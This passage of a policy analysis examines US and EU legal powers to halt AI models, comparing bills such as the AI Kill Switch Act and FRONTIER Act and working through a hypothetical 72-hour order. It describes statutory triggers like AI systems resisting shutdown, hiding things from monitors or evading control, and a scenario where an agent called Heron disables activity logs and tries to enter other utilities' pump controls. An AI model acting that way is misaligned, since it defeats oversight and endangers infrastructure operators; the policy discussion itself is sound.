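people, where *s* is the standard deviation of their answers and *r* is the correlation between each person's first and second answer. Suppose the change is as large as the one after the lockdowns, about 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 4, and that *s* is 1 and *r* is 0.6. The study then needs about 440 people. If it questions different people before and after, *r* is zero and it needs about 1,100 each time.

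A larger panel would allow separate results for each party and for people who lost a product. If 15% of panel members used the withdrawn model, a panel of 3,000 would contain 450 of them. The study could work like this:

1. Every three months, ask the panel how confident they are that the Commerce Department can tell whether an AI model is dangerous, and that it would tell the public the truth. Ask the same about AI companies.
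2. Also ask about a body with no role in AI, such as the National Weather Service. If trust in weather forecasters changes just as much after an order, the order is probably not the cause.
3. When the government issues an order, question the panel again within a week, after three months and after a year. Record who had heard of the order and who had used the model.
4. Give a separate sample descriptions of an invented order. Vary at random whether officials published their reasons, whether they heard from the company first, and whether the president acted alone or under a new law. Name the sitting president in half the descriptions and no president in the rest.
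5. Publish the questions and the planned analysis before the first order.

The fourth step would help settle the disagreement about presidents who act alone. If the penalty appears only when the description names no president, party loyalty probably hid it in the earlier studies. If it appears whether or not the description names a president, it becomes more likely that the emergency in March 2020 explains why no penalty appeared then.

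The interviews a year later would show whether people's trust in the government changes with the evidence. By then the government or independent testers may have published enough to show whether the danger was real. If trust rose after an order and stayed high after people learned that it was a false alarm, the government would have gained trust it had not earned.

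## Writing emergency rules in advance

A legislature can settle many arguments about emergency orders before anyone issues one. It can decide what evidence officials need, who must sign an order, how long the order lasts and who pays if it was a mistake, all before anyone knows which company will be affected. The European Union has done part of this for AI. In early December 2026 the United States had no such statute, only two voluntary arrangements run by the White House and several proposals in Congress.

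### The rules and proposals so far

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June set up classified testing and voluntary reviews of new models. The NSA makes the final decision on which models count as "covered frontier models" (Arnold & Porter, *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight*, 2026). The signed order gives the government up to 30 days with a model before its release, down from a reported 90 in an earlier draft. It disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but does not mention what might happen to a developer that does not take part.

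According to the Center for American Progress, officials reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August and kept it private. It was still unpublished on 13 October. Conner, who also wrote the Center's article, noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to the text, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

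On 29 September companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before there are standards to audit against.

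Since 2 August 2026, Article 93 of the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission tell the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls this a request, but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's older rules on product safety. The Commission must tell them the exact grounds for a measure and normally give them at least ten working days to respond before it acts. In urgent cases it can act first, but must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

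Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress on 23 July (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act followed the same day. It has three Republican and two Democratic sponsors and is pending in a House committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. In November one of the sponsors, Lori Trahan, released a revised version without the original Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. Hashim, Irwin and Ford compared the revision with two newer proposals, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, and judged SAFE AI the strongest (*The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

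| Text | Status in early December 2026 | What it provides | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | In force; its framework is secret | Up to 30 days' government access before trusted partners get a model | Voluntary |
| Accord on Super Intelligence | In effect | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act | In force | Power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Stated grounds, a hearing and EU courts |
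| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in the House | Orders ranging from suspending accounts to a full shutdown, after an incident | Quick reconsideration, but no expiry date |
| FRONTIER Act | July text in committee; revised in November | Power to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use | In the July text, expiry dates, a hearing and court review |
| MONITOR Act | Senate bill from Adam Schiff | Approval required before an advanced model's release | Outside organisations do the testing |
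| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Emergency halts, binding standards and government testers inside companies | Most measures wait 18 months |
| California's recommendations | Published on 18 November; not yet a bill | Immediate shutdown in an emergency | Still to be written |

### Voluntary and secret arrangements

Agencies can write voluntary rules quickly and change them easily, and companies that help to write rules have less reason to fight them. Voluntary rules can also become binding later. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) gives the example of a cybersecurity framework that NIST wrote in 2014 as optional advice. In 2016 officials reorganised the yearly audits of federal agencies around it. A year later the White House gave agencies 90 days to report how they were using it, with their technology budgets at stake.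 Contractors then adopted it, and states such as Ohio and Utah gave companies a defence against data breach lawsuits if they followed it or a similar standard.

Liu's example of failure is President Obama's Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, a voluntary code from 2012. When the administration drafted a binding version in 2015, industry called it excessive, consumer groups found it full of loopholes, and nobody in Congress would sponsor it. Liu attributes the difference to government money, which agencies and contractors needed and Facebook did not. AI developers want federal contracts, so Liu thinks rules for them could follow the cybersecurity path. But since the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, developers may worry about depending on those contracts.

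NIST also published its framework, so any company could read it and any auditor could check a company's practices against it. Some secrecy about AI tests is easy to defend, because a published set of hacking tests would let developers train their models to pass, and detailed results would show attackers which models were most useful. But officials could publish who may take part, how long a review lasts and how a developer can contest the result, since none of this would help attackers.

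The Center for American Progress argues that the arrangement amounts to licensing, because officials set the standard, decide who gets early access and decide when the public can use a model. The Commerce Department forced two models off the market ten days after the executive order disclaimed compulsory licensing. The think tank gives the hypothetical example of officials secretly accepting the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and rejecting the Democratic National Committee. It consistently criticizes this administration, but accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override.

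The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) raises a practical version of the same problem. If the 30 days run out while the developer and the government still disagree, the developer is formally allowed to release the model, but what happened to Anthropic may deter it.

Safety groups have attacked the voluntary approach as too weak. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, ARI (2026) and other organisations wrote that companies' commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Both complaints can be right, because a developer on good terms with the White House can ignore an awkward request, while one on bad terms receives no formal refusal that it could appeal.

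### The trigger and the evidence

A statute can let officials act only after something has gone wrong. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) requires a "covered incident" outside testing. The AI system must have resisted a shutdown, hidden something from its monitors, pursued a goal nobody gave it, or caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage through conduct nobody intended. Outsiders can check whether most of these things happened. But officials would have to wait for the first incident, which is Slate's objection to relying on visible emergencies. The list also leaves out criminals who use a model that follows their instructions, and it may include trivial cases. A coding agent that loosens one safety setting without permission could count as a loss of control, although officials would have to keep their response proportionate.

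The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets the commerce secretary act on a forecast of an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines this as a present or impending risk that a model will materially contribute to about 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model mustזprovide help with certain weapons that is not otherwise publicly available, commit serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. This definition covers misuse and lets the government act before harm occurs, but if an order works, nobody can check whether the prediction behind it was correct.

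Under the July text, if the secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, the department must apply them before making a final finding. But the section on emergency orders does not require the secretary to publish any methods, so a secretary who publishes none can skip the assessment.

Other proposals use a general phrase. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs says the SAFE AI Act's emergency power is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". California's recommendations refer to an emergency. Bureau of AI objected in *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* that these are "standards of judgment, not measurements", and that the summaries did not specify what evidence would meet them. A general phrase can cover dangers that nobody has thought of, but an official under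 pressure would have to decide what it means.

Anthropic has promoted a trigger much like the FRONTIER Act's. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a confidential draft that would let the government block a model only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a high threshold because it has already lost two models to an order. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Anthropic replied that the bill contained policies it had openly supported since June.

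A rule can require more evidence for orders that take more away. The FRONTIER Act lets the secretary issue a provisional order on a "preliminary determination" but requires a full written finding for a final one. That is sensible, but a provisional order can last 45 days, which is a long time to keep a product off the market on a preliminary judgment. At a hearing, the secretary must show "adequate evidence". Federal procurement rules use the same phrase to mean enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a lower standard than "more likely than not".

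### Who decides

A cabinet secretary can decide within hours and answers to a president whom voters can remove, but may also be in a public quarrel with the company. The FRONTIER Act would create an under secretary for AI security whom the commerce secretary must consult but may overrule. This is a weak check because the secretary appoints the under secretary. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* makes a related criticism in its title. Bureau of AI reports that the November revision adds an Office of AI Security. The Kill Switch Act gives the decision to the homeland security secretary, who acts through CISA's director after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

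Congress could instead require a technical body to certify the danger before a secretary decides whether to act. A secretary with a grudge would then need the body's engineers to agree. If the engineers were slow, or too close to the industry, they would delay the response to a real danger. Congress could reduce that delay by letting the secretary act alone for the first few days. It could also require a judge's approval, as for a search warrant. Judges can sign warrants quickly, but they usually hear only the government's side before signing.

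Several proposals give outside testers a role. Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the secretary within 72 hours. Anthropic's draft has a similar deadline and lets developers pay the evaluators, as long as the payment does not depend on the results. Even so, an evaluator who wants the contract renewed has a reason not to report a risk.

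States could also make these decisions. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a Senate draft from September would have overridden state AI laws. State powers are useful if the federal government ignores a danger. But a developer that cannot reliably tell which users are in California might respond to a state order by switching its model off for everyone, as Anthropic did in June.

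Officials may also bypass a careful statute by using a looser one. The July FRONTIER text therefore makes its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official could still cite a different danger, as Lutnick did when he wrote about foreign military intelligence. The clause covers actions based "in substantial part" on catastrophic risk, so a court could examine the official's actual reasons, but the company would first have to sue.

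### How far the order goes and what the company learns

The Kill Switch Act requires orders to be proportionate. Its drafters also wanted regulators to consider increasingly strict measures, from slowing a system down or disabling one capability to moving customers to an earlier version or shutting the system off. The FRONTIER Act allows narrow orders too, limited to certain users, uses or safeguards, but doesn't require the secretary to choose the narrowest one that would work.

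Such a duty would protect customers unconnected to the danger. It could also slow officials down while they rule out alternatives, or produce an empty sentence like the one Hegseth signed about less intrusive measures. The Kill Switch Act would require developers to maintain the ability to suspend particular accounts and patterns of use. Rehearsing those suspensions would help more than extra paperwork, because it would give officials a real alternative to a full shutdown.

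The FRONTIER Act requires notice and a chance to fix the fault before a provisional order, unless the secretary explains in writing why the danger is too imminent to wait, while the Kill Switch Act requires no advance notice. Acting without notice saves time and prevents a developer from releasing its model's weights or destroying records before the order arrives. But a developer given notice may be able to fix the fault before the order would have taken effect. Requiring officials to explain in writing why they skipped notice is a modest burden, though they could soon start copying the same paragraph into every order.

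The July FRONTIER text requires the secretary to give the developer all the information behind the order at the hearing, and the section states no exception for classified material. This would let engineers answer the actual case against their model. But when disclosure could expose a source, officials might leave their best intelligence out of the order or not act at all. Congress could instead let only a judge and an independent tester see the classified material, which would protect sources but require the company to trust people it cannot question. The Kill Switch Act does not address secret evidence.

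### Review and public reporting

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary has another 30 to hold it and decide. The secretary may choose the hearing officer. No court can review a provisional order until there is a final one, except to hear a constitutional challenge to the law or to the secretary's authority under it. This stops a developer from keeping a dangerous model running by finding a sympathetic judge. But a company that believes officials are punishing its speech, as Judge Lin found they had done to Anthropic, might have to wait up to 45 days for a court to rule, and might never get a ruling if the secretary let the order lapse.

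The Kill Switch Act is faster. A company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the department has five days to respond. If the department misses that deadline, the request counts as refused, so an official can reject it by ignoring it. If a missed deadline ended the order instead, the department would have a strong reason to answer. Orders based on false alarms would end quickly, but a justified order would also end if the department failed to respond in time. The company can also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of its being issued.

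Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress would get a copy of every order within three days and a report on their outcomes twice a year. The secretary would have to publish final orders and withdrawals, with redactions, but not provisional orders, so the public might learn the official reasons only after weeks of rumours. Immediate publication could alert attackers to a fault before the developer has closed every route to it. A notice that named the model, the legal power and the end date, but left out the technique, would avoid most of that risk. The Kill Switch Act requires a report to Congress but sets no deadline.

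### Expiry and the record of long emergencies

A measure with a sunset clause expires unless it is renewed, so its supporters must persuade somebody to keep it, rather than its opponents having to persuade somebody to end it. This helps little if the person using the power can renew it alone.

Under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976, presidents can keep an emergency in force for decades by renewing it each year. President Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents were still renewing it 46 years later. By 2025, presidents had declared more than 80 emergencies under the act, and about half were still in force.

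Congress could originally end an emergency by a vote of both houses. A 1983 Supreme Court ruling made such votes ineffective, so Congress now needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house. In 2019 it voted twice to end President Trump's border wall emergency, and he vetoed both resolutions. It did end the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023, with President Biden's signature, a month before he had planned to end it. The long emergencies show that yearly renewal can become routine. Their length does not prove abuse, because most of them support sanctions on foreign governments and groups, and Congress favours many of those sanctions.

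The FRONTIER Act is stricter. A final order lapses after 90 days, and each renewal needs a new, court-reviewable finding based on current facts. But the secretary makes that finding and can renew the order any number of times. Congress could require someone else's consent for the second renewal. The risk is that a deadlocked Congress, or an agency without a leader, would let a necessary order lapse.

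Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney tested whether emergencies harm democracy in *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), using data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016. Democracies were 75% more likely to decline during a state of emergency. If 4% declined in an ordinary year, that would mean 7% in an emergency year, so most emergencies would still pass without a decline. This doesn't prove that declaring an emergency causes the decline, because leaders who already want to weaken democracy may declare emergencies to do it, and the crisis itself may do some of the damage. The finding also may not apply to an order against one product, which is far narrower than a national state of emergency.

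*Emergencies: on the misuse of government powers* (2022), by Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, compares how much constitutions favour the executive in an emergency with what happened after natural disasters. About nine in ten constitutions have emergency provisions. More people died in disasters of similar severity where those provisions gave the executive more advantages, and human rights suffered more where it was easier to declare an emergency. The result on deaths surprised Bjørnskov and Voigt, who thought the most likely explanation was that governments used disasters as a pretext to gain power. Countries that write such constitutions may also differ in other ways, such as how well their rescue services work.

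These studies give some support to making an emergency hard to declare and giving someone outside the executive the power to end it. They provide no basis for choosing between 45 days and 14 days for an AI model.

### Compensation and restoration

Neither the Kill Switch Act nor the July FRONTIER text provides compensation to a company for an order that proves unnecessary. This keeps budget concerns from making officials hesitate to issue an order, but leaves the company and its customers with the whole cost if the officials are wrong.

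Requiring the government to compensate developers for every false alarm would have the opposite fault. Suppose an order costs a developer $20 million and there is a 20% chance that the danger is real. Acting may be right if the possible harm is large, but the government should expect to pay an average of $16 million per order, even if its officials were careful. If it paid only when officials lacked reasonable evidence at the time, it would owe the full amount for careless orders and nothing for careful ones. A judge would then have to decide what evidence was reasonable, perhaps from secret files. Customers such as Legion LegalTech, which had built its product on Fable 5, would need separate protection.

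The FRONTIER Act has the clearest rules for restoring a model. Each order must state what would end it and describe any repair that would remove the danger. The secretary must withdraw the order once the company meets those conditions or the danger passes, and must answer a request for withdrawal within 14 days. Very specific conditions could let a developer fix the tested example without fixing the underlying fault, while vague ones would let officials keep changing what they require.

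Unless the secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. This stops a developer from evading the order by renaming a dangerous product. It could also apply to a safer successor, so the conditions for ending an order should explain how a new model can qualify.

### A 72-hour order under two bills

Suppose a developer called Alder sells a model called Heron. At 8 a.m. on a Monday, a water company reports that a Heron agent switched off its activity logs and tried to enter the pump controls of two other utilities. Nobody is hurt. Officials want to keep Heron out of industrial control systems for 72 hours and leave its other uses alone.

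The table applies each bill as if it alone had become law. If Congress passed both, the two bills might conflict, because the FRONTIER Act is written to be the only route for orders based on imminent catastrophic risk. Neither bill mentions a 72-hour order, but officials could issue one under either.

| Time from the order | FRONTIER Act, July text | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours before (Monday, 8 a.m.) | Once Alder has good reason to believe it lost control of Heron, it has 72 hours to tell Commerce. If lives are at imminent risk, it must tell law enforcement within 24. | Alder has 15 days to report the incident, so officials depend on the water company. |
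| 7 to 3 hours before | Testers try to reproduce the behaviour. The commerce secretary must decide whether it creates an imminent risk of mass injury or $1 billion in damage. | CISA's director establishes that the incident happened, and consults Commerce and the intelligence director. |
| 3 hours before | The secretary sends Alder the facts and gives it until 4 p.m. to fix the fault or object. | Officials can call Alder, but the bill doesn't require it. |
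| The order (4 p.m.) | A provisional order takes effect on delivery. It describes the conduct, the restrictions and what would end them. | Alder must carry out the order, preserve Heron's weights and records, notify affected users where practicable and confirm that it has complied. |
| 20 hours after | Alder proposes a repair, and asks for a hearing and an early end to the order. The secretary has 30 days for the hearing request and 14 for the other. | Alder proposes a repair and asks for reconsideration. The department has five days. |
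| 48 hours after | Alder could have waited another eight days to request a hearing. | The time for requesting reconsideration runs out. |
| 72 hours after (Thursday, 4 p.m.) | The secretary withdraws the order under its own terms and must publish the withdrawal. Congress's copy of the order is due. | The order ends only if officials wrote an end time into it. Alder's answer is due 68 hours later. |

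Under both bills, the order can end before anyone has to rule on Alder's objections. Officials could voluntarily hold a hearing at hour 48, with someone from outside the department presiding. That person would need to know whether Heron repeated the behaviour, whether the repair works and whether the order has to cover every control system. Engineers could probably give useful answers in two days.

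The July FRONTIER text also discourages officials from choosing a short order. If the repair fails at hour 80, after the order has ended, the secretary cannot issue another provisional order on the same facts, and can issue a final order only while a provisional one is in force. The failed repair might count as a new fact, but a cautious lawyer would advise taking all 45 days at the start. Congress could remove that incentive by letting officials extend a short order up to the 45-day limit. In the meantime, the secretary could make the order end only after 72 hours and a successful test of the repair.

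If the incident were instead a jailbreak report like Amazon's, the Kill Switch Act would give officials no power to act, because the jailbreak came from testing and the model had not escaped anyone's control. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary would probably have to show that the jailbreak helped attackers with a cyberweapon in ways not otherwise publicly available, and that harm on the required scale was imminent. The government did not publish a comparison with GPT-5.5 in June, but such a comparison could then decide whether the order was lawful.
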